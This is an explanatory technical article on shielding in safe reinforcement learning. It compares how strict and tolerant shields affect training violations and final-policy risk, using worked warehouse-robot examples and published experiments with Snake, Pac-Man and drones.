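# Accepting small early risks in reinforcement learning to explore efficiently and lower long-term risk

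## What counts as risk while an agent is learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent learns which actions bring the most reward overall. Computer scientists have used the method for the board game Go, autonomous driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare. The method does not guarantee safety. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) attribute this partly to the need to explore, because an agent that does not yet know what its actions do will sometimes choose a harmful one.

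Suppose a warehouse robot carrying packages to an exit reaches a junction and must choose between two corridors. It loses 10 points for travel time in the short corridor and 40 in the long one. The short corridor is narrow and a fork-lift truck also uses it, so the two vehicles can meet head-on. The robot loses 500 points if they collide. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) sets the same collision penalty in a similar simulated warehouse. The other numbers are illustrative.

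Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. If the robot enters the short corridor, it meets the fork-lift with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets through. When it meets the fork-lift, it can reverse or keep going. The probability of a collision is 0.2 if it reverses and 0.9 if it keeps going. If it enters the long corridor, a stray fork-lift hits it at once with probability 0.001.

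A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its action in each state. "Take the short corridor, and reverse on meeting the fork-lift" is a policy, and it loses about 20 points a trip on average (10 for time, and 500 × 0.02 for collisions). Always taking the long corridor loses about 40, and taking the short corridor and pressing on loses about 55. The long corridor is safer by a factor of twenty but slow, so the safest policy here does not have the best score.

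The robot does not know any of these probabilities at the start. To learn them it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. A common method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small fixed probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best estimate so far. Jansen and colleagues used ε = 0.05 over 300 training episodes. With two actions available, half of the random picks match the action the robot already favours, so it departs from its estimate in 2.5% of its decisions, or seven or eight times in 300 visits to the junction. The agent eventually tries every available action this way, but the random picks take no account of danger. A robot that has already learned to reverse will still press on in one of every forty meetings with the fork-lift, for as long as ε stays at 0.05.

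### Action risk, training violations and final-policy risk

A violation is an event that the safety requirement forbids, here a collision. People use "risk" for at least three quantities that involve violations, and a claim about taking risk now to reduce risk later means little unless the reader knows which of them it compares.

Action risk belongs to a single decision. It is the probability of a later violation if the agent takes this action now and the safest available actions afterwards. Jansen and colleagues compute it by model checking, a verification technique that works out from a model whether, or how probably, a system meets a specification. The calculation runs backwards from the violation. Let V_h(s) be the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. In a collision state V is 1, and in every other state V_0 is 0. For all remaining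 cases

V_h(s) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_(h−1)(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum for one particular action is the risk of that action, and the minimum picks out the safest action. When the robot faces the fork-lift, V_1 is the smaller of 0.2 and 0.9, so 0.2. One step earlier, entering the short corridor therefore has a risk of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, against 0.001 for the long corridor.

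The horizon h is the number of future steps included in the risk calculation. With a horizon of one step, the short corridor has a risk of zero and looks safer than the long one, because no collision can happen there before the second step. A longer horizon corrects this mistake, but errors in the model accumulate as the horizon grows, and over unlimited time the probability of a violation is often one whatever the agent does. Jansen and colleagues chose ten steps. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery, and note that computing time grows only linearly with the horizon and with the numbers of states and actions. The main obstacle is the number of states, which can be very large in a realistic environment.

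Training violations are those that occur while the agent is learning. Their number depends on the model, but also on how the agent explores, how long it trains and what safeguards are in place.

Final-policy risk is the probability that the policy obtained after training causes a violation in one run. This is close to what a safety requirement usually limits. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy safe if its probability of ever reaching a bad state from the start is at most a limit ν. Action risk can badly understate final-policy risk because it assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible from the next step onwards. For example, entering the short corridor has an action risk of 0.02, but a policy that enters it and then continues has a final-policy risk of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

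Fewer violations during training can also accompany a riskier final policy. Suppose two robots train for 300 trips each, always by the short corridor, so that each expects to meet the fork-lift 30 times. One robot has a guard, a program that takes over at every meeting and makes the robot reverse. It can expect 30 × 0.2 = 6 collisions. But suppose the learning algorithm credits the result to the robot's command, "press on", rather than to the guard's action. Pressing on then looks as good as reversing really is, and may well end up in the final policy. The other robot has no guard. It presses on in its first ten meetings, with 9 expected collisions, then learns to reverse and does so in the other twenty, with 4 more. When the operator switches the guard off after training, the first robot may press on and so collide more often than the second.

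| | Robot trained with a guard | Robot trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Action risk of entering the short corridor | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Expected training violations | 6 | 13 |
| Final-policy risk, no guard | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The guard cut training violations by more than half, but the robot that trained with it is more than four times as dangerous after training, when the guard is switched off. The action risk is the same in both columns because it depends on the model, not on what either robot has learned. Had the operator left the guard on, the guarded robot would also have run a risk of 0.02 per trip, with fewer collisions during training.

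### What a shield does

The guard in this example is a crude shield, a component that blocks or replaces an agent's action when the action breaks a safety rule. Engineers can make reinforcement learning safer in other ways, such as changing the reward to favour safe actions or giving the agent a second cost to keep within bounds. With both of these methods, the agent still makes the final choice of action, whereas a shield can override that choice.

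A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, so the agent in effect learns in a smaller MDP without the unsafe actions. This is easy to set up because several standard learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. A post-shield sits between the agent and the environment. The agent can choose any action, and the shield replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. This works with almost any agent, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy.

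Post-shields raise the same problem of assigning credit that misled the guarded robot. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) consider two solutions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The agent can assign a punishment to the action the shield rejected, and so learn that the action is bad without suffering the consequences. Or it can assign the substitute action's reward to the rejected action, but then unsafe actions may become part of a policy that is optimal only with the shield in place. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases, because even punishment does not guarantee that the agent learns to avoid every unsafe action. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield actually executed. This removes the false credit but leaves the agent with no experience of the action it first chose.

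### The classical shield

Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shield to rule out violations altogether, both during and after training. This requires a coarse model, or abstraction, of what the environment could do, but not the probabilities of the MDP. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the abstraction permits, and the shield must keep the agent out of the bad states whichever of those moves it makes.

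To solve the game, an algorithm first marks the bad states as dangerous. It then adds every state where each action the agent can take could lead to a dangerous state, depending on how the environment responds. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if every possible outcome stays inside that region.

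Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to protect the valve. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank, and by then it would be too late to close the valve. The shield blocks the action even if this almost never happens, because it is calculated from the possible flows without regard to their probability.

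Within these terms, the shield is no stricter than it has to be. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would create a real chance of a violation that no later choice could remove. They also prove that the shield always allows at least one action while the agent is in the winning region, since every state there has, by construction, an action that keeps the agent in the region.

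This kind of shield also doesn't have to slow learning. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in a grid with a second drone, which they modeled as trying to ram it. Over five runs, the shielded agent had no violations and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed to reach a similar reward. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

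A classical shield fails when every action could lead to a violation by chance. In the warehouse, it blocks the short corridor because the fork-lift may appear and reversing may fail. It also blocks the long corridor, because a stray fork-lift hits the robot on one trip in a thousand. The shield treats a risk of 0.001 the same as a risk of 0.9. The junction is therefore a dangerous state, the proof that the shield never runs out of actions no longer applies, and the robot has no permitted action. Real systems are often like this. A drone cannot rule out a collision with aircraft that behave erratically, and sensors occasionally fail. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot be computed if no safe action exists, and that the practical remedy is to require less safety. Heck and colleagues warn that even when some actions remain, a shield that blocks any action with a tiny chance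 of a later violation may block most of them.

### The claim and where it comes from

Jansen and colleagues proposed relaxing the classical shield to allow actions whose risk is not too far above that of the safest one. In their introduction, they admit that any shield may restrict exploration and leave the agent with a poor policy, then write that accepting small short-term risks "may allow for efficient exploration and limit the risk long ...". They begin that sentence with "Intuitively" and use it to motivate ways of loosening a shield while the agent runs. They do not prove the claim, and their experiments compare learning with a shield to learning without one, not a tolerant shield to a strict one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, a conference paper by the same five researchers from the same year, repeats the sentence word for word.

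The "short-term risks" in the sentence are most naturally read as action risks, the small chances of a violation that a shield allows at single decisions. "The risk long-term" is less clear. It could mean final-policy risk or the total number of violations in training and in use. The robot that trained without a guard has the lower final-policy risk. However, it had seven more collisions in training than the guarded robot and has only 0.07 fewer per trip afterward, so the totals become equal after 100 further trips. For a robot that will make only fifty, the guard was the better choice by this measure. The risks in that example were also too large for the claim as worded to cover, since pressing on ended in a collision nine times out of ten.

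Koenighofer and colleagues have since run an experiment that comes closer to testing the claim. A simulated drone had to deliver a package past some buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. They trained it without a shield and with shields that used an absolute limit θ of 0, 0.03 or 0.05, where θ is the highest action risk allowed at a single decision, over a horizon of 20 steps. Lower limits led to fewer violations in training. Yet the drone learned faster and earned more reward with a limit of 0.03 or 0.05 than with a limit of zero or no shield. This is good evidence, though from only one small grid, for the part of the claim about efficient exploration. It doesn't support the part about long-term risk, because the drone with the limit of zero had the fewest training violations. That drone learned to take the long way round the building and earned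 less reward.

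## Why might an agent that takes no risks end up less safe?

An agent that takes no risks has few accidents in training, as the delivery drone with a limit of zero did. The argument that it may still end up less safe is about what it fails to learn. It has four premises:

1. The agent does not know how risky some of its possible actions are.
2. If it knew more, it could act more safely in later episodes.
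3. It cannot learn this, or cannot learn it soon enough, without taking some risk.
4. Over the remaining episodes, the safer behaviour prevents more violations than the learning causes.

If all four premises are true, an agent that refuses every risk will have more violations in the long run than one that accepts some. The first premise holds for almost any agent that still needs to explore, but the others depend on the case. The third is the easiest to challenge, because an engineer whose model is good enough to compute a shield may be able to teach the agent another way.

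Accepting risk could make an agent safer in three ways. By trying an uncertain action, the agent may find that the action is safer than its usual one. It may also learn the task sooner, and so spend fewer episodes in the early stage when it makes the most mistakes. Finally, it may learn to avoid a danger by encountering it, whereas an agent that has always had a shield to block unsafe actions may not know what to avoid once the shield is gone.

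### Trying an unknown route

Suppose a robot has a familiar route with a 1% risk of a violation per episode, and a new route opens whose risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The new route's average risk is 2.55%, so a robot that minimizes risk only for the next episode will never try it. A shield that applied an absolute limit of 1% to this average would also block the new route every time.

Fifty trials of the new route produce 50 × 0.0255 = 1.275 expected violations, which is 0.775 more than the 0.5 expected from fifty episodes on the familiar route. We assume for now that the trials reveal the new route's true risk. If that risk is 0.1%, the robot switches to the new route and reduces expected violations by 0.009 per episode. If it is 5%, the robot returns to the familiar route and there is no reduction. The average reduction is 0.5 × 0.009 = 0.0045 per episode, which makes up for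 the extra violations after 0.775 / 0.0045 ≈ 172 more episodes, or about 222 in total. Over 1,000 episodes, the expected total is 6.5 violations for a robot that explores and 10 for one that doesn't.

These figures are averages. In half of all cases, the new route is the dangerous one and exploring only does harm. The robot then has 2.5 expected violations during the trials instead of 0.5, and it never makes up the difference.

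Fifty trials also don't reveal the truth. A route with a 5% risk gets through fifty episodes without a violation with probability 0.95^50 ≈ 0.077, or about 8% of the time. A route with a 0.1% risk has at least one violation in fifty episodes about 5% of the time. Suppose the robot adopts the new route only if all fifty trials pass without a violation. It will then sometimes adopt a dangerous route and sometimes reject a safe one, and its average saving falls to

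0.5 × 0.951 × 0.009 − 0.5 × 0.077 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0027

per episode. Exploring now pays only after about 333 episodes. That figure is somewhat pessimistic because it treats the choice as final, while a robot that kept counting violations would eventually notice that it had adopted a 5% route.

The robot can do much better by giving up at the first violation. A single violation, even on the fiftieth trial, makes the 5% risk at least four times as likely as the 0.1% risk, so there is no reason to carry on. On a dangerous route, the robot makes about 18 trials on average instead of fifty. The expected number of violations over the first fifty episodes, including those back on the familiar route, is about 0.65. After about 105 episodes, exploring leads to fewer expected violations in total than staying on the familiar route. In this example, a good stopping rule helps more than perfect information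 at the end of fifty trials.

The result depends on how long the robot will be in use. If it has only 100 episodes left, none of these plans is worthwhile. If a hundred robots share what one of them learns, they break even within a few trips each.

Whether exploring is worthwhile depends even more on what the robot believes at the start. Suppose the chance that the new route is the safe one is 10% rather than 50%. With perfect information, exploring would be worthwhile after 2,000 episodes. With real trials it never would be, because even fifty episodes without a violation would only lower the new route's expected risk from 4.5% to 2.2%, which is still worse than the familiar route. The robot would therefore return to the familiar route whatever happened in the trials. It would need a longer series of trials, at greater risk, before any result could change its decision.

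The calculation also treats every violation as equally bad and assumes that the robot survives them all, but a robot wrecked beyond repair in its first collision can't use what it has learned.

In experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield estimated from the agent's own data tended to keep the agent near paths it had already explored. This happened because less explored states had wider ranges of possible risk, which made them look more dangerous.

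### Does risk make learning faster?

If taking risks speeds up learning, the agent may have fewer dangerous episodes overall. Most experiments suggest the opposite, because accidents end episodes early, so an agent that keeps crashing experiences little of the task.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) studied agents that cannot see the full state of their environment, such as a rover with unreliable readings of its position. Their shield tracks every state the agent might be in. It allows an action only if the agent can still be certain of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. Like the classical shield, it does not need the transition probabilities.

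An environment with three regions illustrates the benefit of a shield. Region A has no dangers but no way to the goal, region B always leads to the goal, and region C carries a small chance of a violation. An agent that chooses at random enters B in only a third of its early episodes. If C offers a shorter way to the reward, it may look better than B for a long time. The shield blocks A and C, so the agent spends all its episodes in B.

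One of the six tasks was a maze with hidden traps. An agent acting at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it reached the goal in about 47 steps on average, still acting at random, so it received the reward it needed to learn from. Accidents could also lead an agent to learn the wrong behavior. In another task, the agent had to cross a grid while avoiding patrolling robots. The unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrols never reached, and it scored −100 on average, when the best possible score was 991.

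*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that could slip into lava. With either of two shields, the agent earned a high reward early in training and had few violations. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

Jansen and colleagues tested a shield that overruled an agent at dangerous moments in Pac-Man, a game where ghosts chase the player through a maze. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without. The higher score is partly due to the shield's interventions, so it does not show how much the agent itself learned.

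Carr and colleagues also found a case where the shield hindered the agent. In their Refuel task, a rover has to cross a six-by-six grid to the opposite corner, avoiding an obstacle on the diagonal. Every move uses energy, and the rover can recharge only at certain stations. A collision or an empty battery ends the episode. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge just before it might stray too far from a station. Reaching the goal on one charge takes some luck, so the rover may need several attempts.

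In one experiment, the maximum length of an episode varied. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover could run out of time before reaching the goal and so never receive a reward. The unshielded rover took risks with its battery and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. The difference faded as episodes got longer because the shielded rover had time for more attempts.

The Refuel results confirm that an agent that refuses all risk can fail to learn a task. However, taking risks earned the unshielded rover more reward without making it safer, since it still ran out of fuel in some episodes. Carr and colleagues could solve the problem without accidents by giving the rover more time.

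Learning from small risks is also slow, because the smaller the risk an agent accepts, the longer it has to wait for an accident it can learn from. An action with a 1% risk has about a 60% chance of causing no violations in fifty trials. In one of the six tasks, where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, the shield blocked moves that would very rarely have led to a collision. The unshielded agent made those moves, almost always without colliding, and earned about as much reward as the shielded one.

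### Learning about danger in the game Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) removed the shield to test what agents had learned. They used a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through a network of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. A violation is a collision with the other snake or the snake's own body. The opponent was a program that had already learned the game.

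At each crossing, the shield calculates the action risk of every corridor and blocks those above an absolute limit θ. If all of them are above the limit, it leaves only the safest. The agent in the main experiments used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. The researchers trained it for 270,000 steps under four conditions:

- without a shield;
- with a shield that blocked actions above θ = 0.01 and gave no feedback;
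- with an "informed shield" at θ = 0.01, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every action it blocked;
- with an informed shield at θ = 0.5, which blocked only actions more likely than not to end in a collision.

Alshiekh and colleagues considered punishing the agent for rejected actions, and this feedback works similarly. Without it, a dangerous corridor may still look attractive to the agent after the shield is removed.

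During training, the agents with shields all earned more reward than the one without. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and tested the current policy in 1,000 games with no shield. In these tests, the agent that had trained without a shield earned the most reward and had the fewest collisions. The result held for a cautious agent, which got its reward mainly from apples, and was even clearer for a reckless agent, which also got a reward for cutting off the opponent and therefore had to go near it.

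After training, they ran each version of the reckless agent for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one at θ = 0.01:

| Training condition | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Wins lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield without feedback, θ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, θ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, θ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 184 |

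With the shield on, the snakes never lost by collision; they lost only when the opponent finished its apples first. The last column therefore roughly measures how much each agent relied on the shield to avoid collisions. The drop in wins was almost five times as large for the agent trained with a shield and no feedback as for the agent trained without a shield.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to avoid a danger by encountering it, and that a shield can prevent that learning. It is weaker evidence for accepting small risks early. The unshielded agent accepted every risk, including large ones, and the comparison leaves out its collisions during training. Whether those collisions were justified depends on how many games the agent would later play without a shield. The researchers also did not test a permissive shield without feedback, which would have isolated the effect of tolerance.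 The closest test was the informed shield at θ = 0.5, which let the snake take corridors with up to an even chance of a collision. The agent trained with that shield won fewer unshielded games than the agent trained with the strict informed shield. The table also gives only one result for each condition, so it does not show how much results would vary between training runs.

### Can information replace accidents?

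If an agent could learn from an informed shield everything it would learn from crashing, the third premise would be false, and nobody would need to accept accidents for the agent to learn. In Snake, the agent trained with the strict shield but no feedback had 172 fewer wins than the one trained without a shield. Adding feedback recovered 78 of those wins, a little under half.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the feedback comes at the wrong moment. An unshielded snake loses 100 points when it crashes, whereas the informed shield deducts them earlier, when the snake reaches a crossing and chooses a corridor that might lead to a crash. This may make it harder for the agent to learn what the real danger is. The size of the penalty is probably also a problem. At θ = 0.01, a corridor with a 2% risk of a collision incurs the same 100-point penalty as a game the snake is certain to lose, although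 the expected loss from a collision there is only 2 points.

One remedy is to penalize the agent more for commands that need larger corrections. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a safety filter, a kind of post-shield that changes an unsafe command by the smallest amount that makes it safe. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of that change from a drone's reward. Commands that need larger corrections are more dangerous, and the penalty lets the agent learn this before any violation occurs. They expect this to lead to a safe policy in principle, but warn that it may not in practice. The weight of the penalty also has to suit the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), only heavier penalties reduced the number of corrections for a simulated quadrotor, while a light penalty worked best in a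 navigation task where an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal.

The most convincing results come from Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They used a safety filter while training teams of simulated robots to cross an arena, then removed it for testing. They give two reasons why such robots fail. First, an unsafe command that the filter corrects can look as good as a safe one, which is the same false credit that misled the guarded robot in the warehouse. Second, the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so they have no experience of handling them.

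With three robots and four obstacles, a standard learning algorithm produced policies that reached every goal but collided in 98.3% of test episodes. A version with penalties, similar in spirit to an informed shield, reduced this to 44.0%. But only 11.4% of its robots reached their goals, because the penalty discouraged them from going near anything, and every route through the crowded arena passed close to something. When the robots learned only from the movements they had made, and not from the commands the filter had replaced, the figure was 8.0%. This solved the first problem but not the second. With sixteen robots in the arena, every episode had a collision.

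To solve the second problem, Gadipudi and colleagues generated artificial near-collisions, computed the filter's response to each, and trained the policy to copy those responses. During training, the robots never had to enter these states and had no collisions. In 1,800 test episodes without the filter, robots that could sense only their surroundings had no collisions, whether alone or in teams of three. With sixteen robots, more than five times as many as in training, 7.0% of episodes in the most crowded layout had a collision.

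The third premise can therefore be false for dangers that a model already describes. An agent can learn to avoid these dangers without a single accident if someone shows it the right response in the right situations. Feedback on blocked actions is a crude way to do this, and the disappointing results in Snake may be due more to that method than to the idea of learning without accidents.

A shield would not help the robot with the new route, because neither the engineer nor the agent knows whether the route's risk is 0.1% or 5%. Somebody could first gather evidence in an easier way, such as by inspecting the route, but otherwise the robot has to try it. Discovering safer actions is therefore a much stronger reason to accept risk than learning about dangers that a shield can already detect.

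### Leaving the shield on or taking it away

An agent that relies on its shield is a problem only if someone removes the shield. In Snake, all four versions of the reckless agent won between 906 and 925 games with a shield in place, so how they had trained made almost no difference. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If a filter prevents every violation and blocks nothing it could safely allow, an agent trained with it converges to the best policy that meets the safety requirement. Such an agent loses nothing in the long run by taking no risks, as long as the filter stays on. The result does not apply to a filter that blocks too much, or to a setting like the warehouse, where every action carries some risk.

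*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes the filter a permanent part of the design. Its robots train and operate with it, and learn tactics that rarely trigger it.

There are still reasons to remove a shield. Carr and colleagues note that some shields are stricter than necessary and that a learned policy is easier to verify without one. For teams of robots, computing time can be the deciding factor. The filter that Gadipudi and colleagues used for training needs the position and intended movement of every robot. With twenty robots, it takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, while each robot's own policy takes 0.6 milliseconds.

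Carr and colleagues compared two ways of removing the shield after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. In one, they switched it off suddenly. In the other, they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero, so that the agent increasingly felt the consequences of its own choices. In both cases it went on learning. An episode can contain at most one violation, and the numbers are averages over the six tasks:

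| Training condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Suddenly removing the shield led to many violations, but after learning there were still only about half as many as with unshielded training. In Snake, by contrast, the unshielded agent was the safest once the shields were gone. One likely reason is that the Snake researchers tested each policy without further training, while these agents had thousands of episodes to adjust. Another is that the Snake agent learned to play well without a shield, whereas the unshielded agents here often failed to learn the task. They saw only part of their environment and seldom received a reward, so they learned little from their 3,153 accidents.

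Removing the shield gradually worked far better. The agents had 27 violations during learning and only five afterward, when the shield was gone. The first number is low partly because the shield was still preventing some violations. The agents did accept some risk during learning, but only after they had begun to master the task, when they were less likely to make mistakes.

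## How does a probabilistic shield let small risks through?

Carr and colleagues exposed their agents to danger by switching a strict shield off more and more often. A probabilistic shield can stay on throughout, because it allows some risky actions and blocks others. To build one, Jansen and colleagues learn how the other agents in the environment behave, put that behaviour into a model that covers only safety, use the model to calculate the risk of each action, and block actions that are too risky compared with the safest one.

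### From observations to risks

The danger in the warehouse comes from the other fork-lifts, so the shield has to predict where they will go. Jansen and colleagues describe the warehouse as a map of crossings joined by corridors. They watch the fork-lifts in small maps and count which corridor each one takes at each crossing. They keep separate counts for each broad zone the robot can be in, such as near and to the north. For example, if a fork-lift reached a crossing 50 times while the robot was in that zone, and went north 40 times and east 10 times, the model gives it a probability of 0.8 of going north and 0.2 of going east whenever the robot is there.

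Broad zones matter because good estimates need a lot of data. *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how much. By that formula, estimating one probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 independent observations. Getting within 1 point takes about 18,400, and a shield may need that precision to distinguish a 2% risk from a 4% risk. A turn that never occurred in the observations gets a probability of zero, so the shield treats it as impossible. The 2018 paper mentions that the counts could instead be converted with a softmax function, which would give every turn at least a small probability.

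The second step combines these predictions with the map of the real warehouse to make an MDP. Each state records where every vehicle is and whose turn it is to move. The MDP leaves out packages and rewards, which don't affect whether two vehicles collide, so it is far smaller. In Pac-Man, for example, each dot is either eaten or not, so every extra dot doubles the number of states. Jansen and colleagues estimate that the classic maze has roughly 10^12 states without the dots and 10^50 with them.

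Even 10^12 states are too many to check at once, so the third step relies on shortcuts. The calculation covers only the next ten steps, leaves out ghosts too far away to matter, and is done separately for each decision. Separate calculations are valid because an action's risk depends only on the safest later actions, which the shield never blocks. The smallest maze required 5,912 calculations, which took about ten minutes on one processor core. The largest required 269,426, which took about five and a half hours.

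Another shortcut is to calculate the risk from each ghost alone and combine the results. If one ghost would catch Pac-Man with probability 0.02 and another with probability 0.03, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.049. This can understate the danger. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, Pac-Man can flee from either ghost alone by running towards the other end. Both risks, and therefore the combined risk, may come out close to zero even though Pac-Man is trapped.

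### The relative threshold

In the fourth step, the shield allows an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in that state

where δ is the relative threshold, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent can choose between actions with risks of 2%, 4% and 10%:

| Action risk | Risk × 0.5 | Allowed at δ = 0.5? | Risk × 0.2 | Allowed at δ = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | Yes | 0.4% | Yes |
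| 4% | 2% | Yes | 0.8% | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | No | 2% | Yes |

An allowed action can be up to 1/δ times as risky as the safest one, so twice as risky at δ = 0.5 and five times as risky at δ = 0.2. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest action (or several, if they tie), and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The safest action always passes the test, so the agent always has at least one option, whereas a classical shield could leave it with none. The shield stores the risks in a table, so an operator can change δ at any time without recalculating them.

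Heck and colleagues extend the rule to agents that choose at random by testing the average risk of the agent's choice, weighted by the probability of each action. Suppose an agent favours the 2% action above and explores with ε = 0.05. It picks each of the other two actions about 1.7% of the time, so its average risk is 2.17%. A fairly strict shield, with δ = 0.9, allows this occasional exploration, although it would block the 4% and 10% actions if the agent chose either of them outright.

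Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because some states are more dangerous than others, and a fixed limit might block every action in the worst of them. But a relative threshold can block a small risk and allow a much larger one. At the warehouse junction, the long corridor has a risk of 0.001 and the short one 0.02, which is twenty times as high. When the robot meets the fork-lift, reversing has a risk of 0.2 and pressing on 0.9, which is only 4.5 times as high. A shield at δ = 0.2 blocks the short corridor but would allow the robot to press on. It would be sensible to allow the short corridor and then make the robot reverse, but no single δ can do both. Allowing the corridor requires a δ of 0.05 or less, while preventing the robot from pressing on requires one above 0.22.

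Heck and colleagues say δ is hard to tune, and this is one reason. They also point out that a δ-shield does not limit the risk of a whole run.

### When the safest action has no risk

When some action in a state has a risk of exactly zero, the lowest risk is zero, so an action passes only if δ × risk(a) is also zero. For any δ above 0, only actions with no risk pass, so lowering δ from 1 to 0.5, or even to 0.001, changes nothing in that state. At δ = 0, the shield allows every action, even one that is certain to cause a collision.

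Such states are probably common, because the calculation looks only a few steps ahead. If the robot can turn away from a fork-lift and stay out of reach for ten steps, turning away has zero risk, and the shield blocks any alternative with a risk of even one in a million. A very small risk has nearly the same effect as zero. If the safest action has a risk of one in a million, a shield at δ = 0.01 blocks every action with a risk above one in ten thousand.

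Gaps in the data can make this worse. Suppose the fork-lifts sometimes use a corridor, but never did while the researchers were watching. The model may then give that corridor a risk of zero, and the shield will block every route with a small known risk and force the robot into the corridor, where the danger is unknown.

The problem also affects the delivery drone experiment, the best evidence so far for tolerating risk. The shield assigned no risk to the route around the building, so the drone could take it even with a risk limit of zero. A δ-shield would probably have kept the drone on that route at any δ above 0, just as the limit of zero did. The experiment therefore supports tolerating small risks, but not using a δ-shield to do so.

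### Additive and absolute limits

One alternative is an additive allowance, which lets an action exceed the lowest risk by a fixed amount. With an allowance of 0.05, the shield allows risks of up to 0.051 at the junction, so the robot can take the short corridor. When the robot meets the fork-lift, the limit is 0.25, and the shield stops the robot from pressing on. This shield also always allows the safest action, and it works in states with a zero-risk action because it still allows risks of up to 0.05 there. Heck and colleagues include an additive shield in their experiments.

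The drawback is that the allowance is the same in every state. An agent with an almost perfectly safe option can still take a 5% risk, and can do so again at the next decision. The relative threshold is stricter in these states, which is useful if the safe option gives up little reward but can hold the agent back when it needs to explore.

The drone's shields applied an absolute limit θ to each action's risk, regardless of how risky the other actions were. At θ = 0.05, the robot may enter the short corridor. If it then meets the fork-lift, both of its actions exceed the limit and the shield blocks them both. In such states, the shield in Snake fell back on the safest action. Koenighofer and colleagues also suggest a fixed action such as braking or landing. If the fallback is the safest action, the robot reverses, so the absolute limit also gives the sensible result.

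Jansen and colleagues also consider a stricter absolute limit, where each action's risk is calculated as if the agent will then make the most dangerous choices rather than the safest. Entering the short corridor would then count as a risk of 0.09, because the robot might keep going. If an action passed this test, its risk would stay within the limit whatever the agent did next. However, they warn that such a shield could restrict the agent too much or leave it with no action at all.

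A shield can also compare probabilities of staying safe instead of probabilities of a violation. This sounds like the same thing, but the results are very different. The 2018 paper defined its shield this way, and so do Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021), in *TEMPEST*, a free software tool that computes shields. Their relative threshold λ blocks an action if its probability of staying safe is less than λ times the best available. If the lowest risk is r, the highest risk allowed is

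r + (1 − λ)(1 − r)

which is the lowest risk plus an allowance that shrinks as the state becomes more dangerous. For λ = 0.95, the limit is about 0.051 at the junction and 0.24 when the robot meets the fork-lift. This version therefore behaves much like an additive shield and does not break down when the safest action has no risk.

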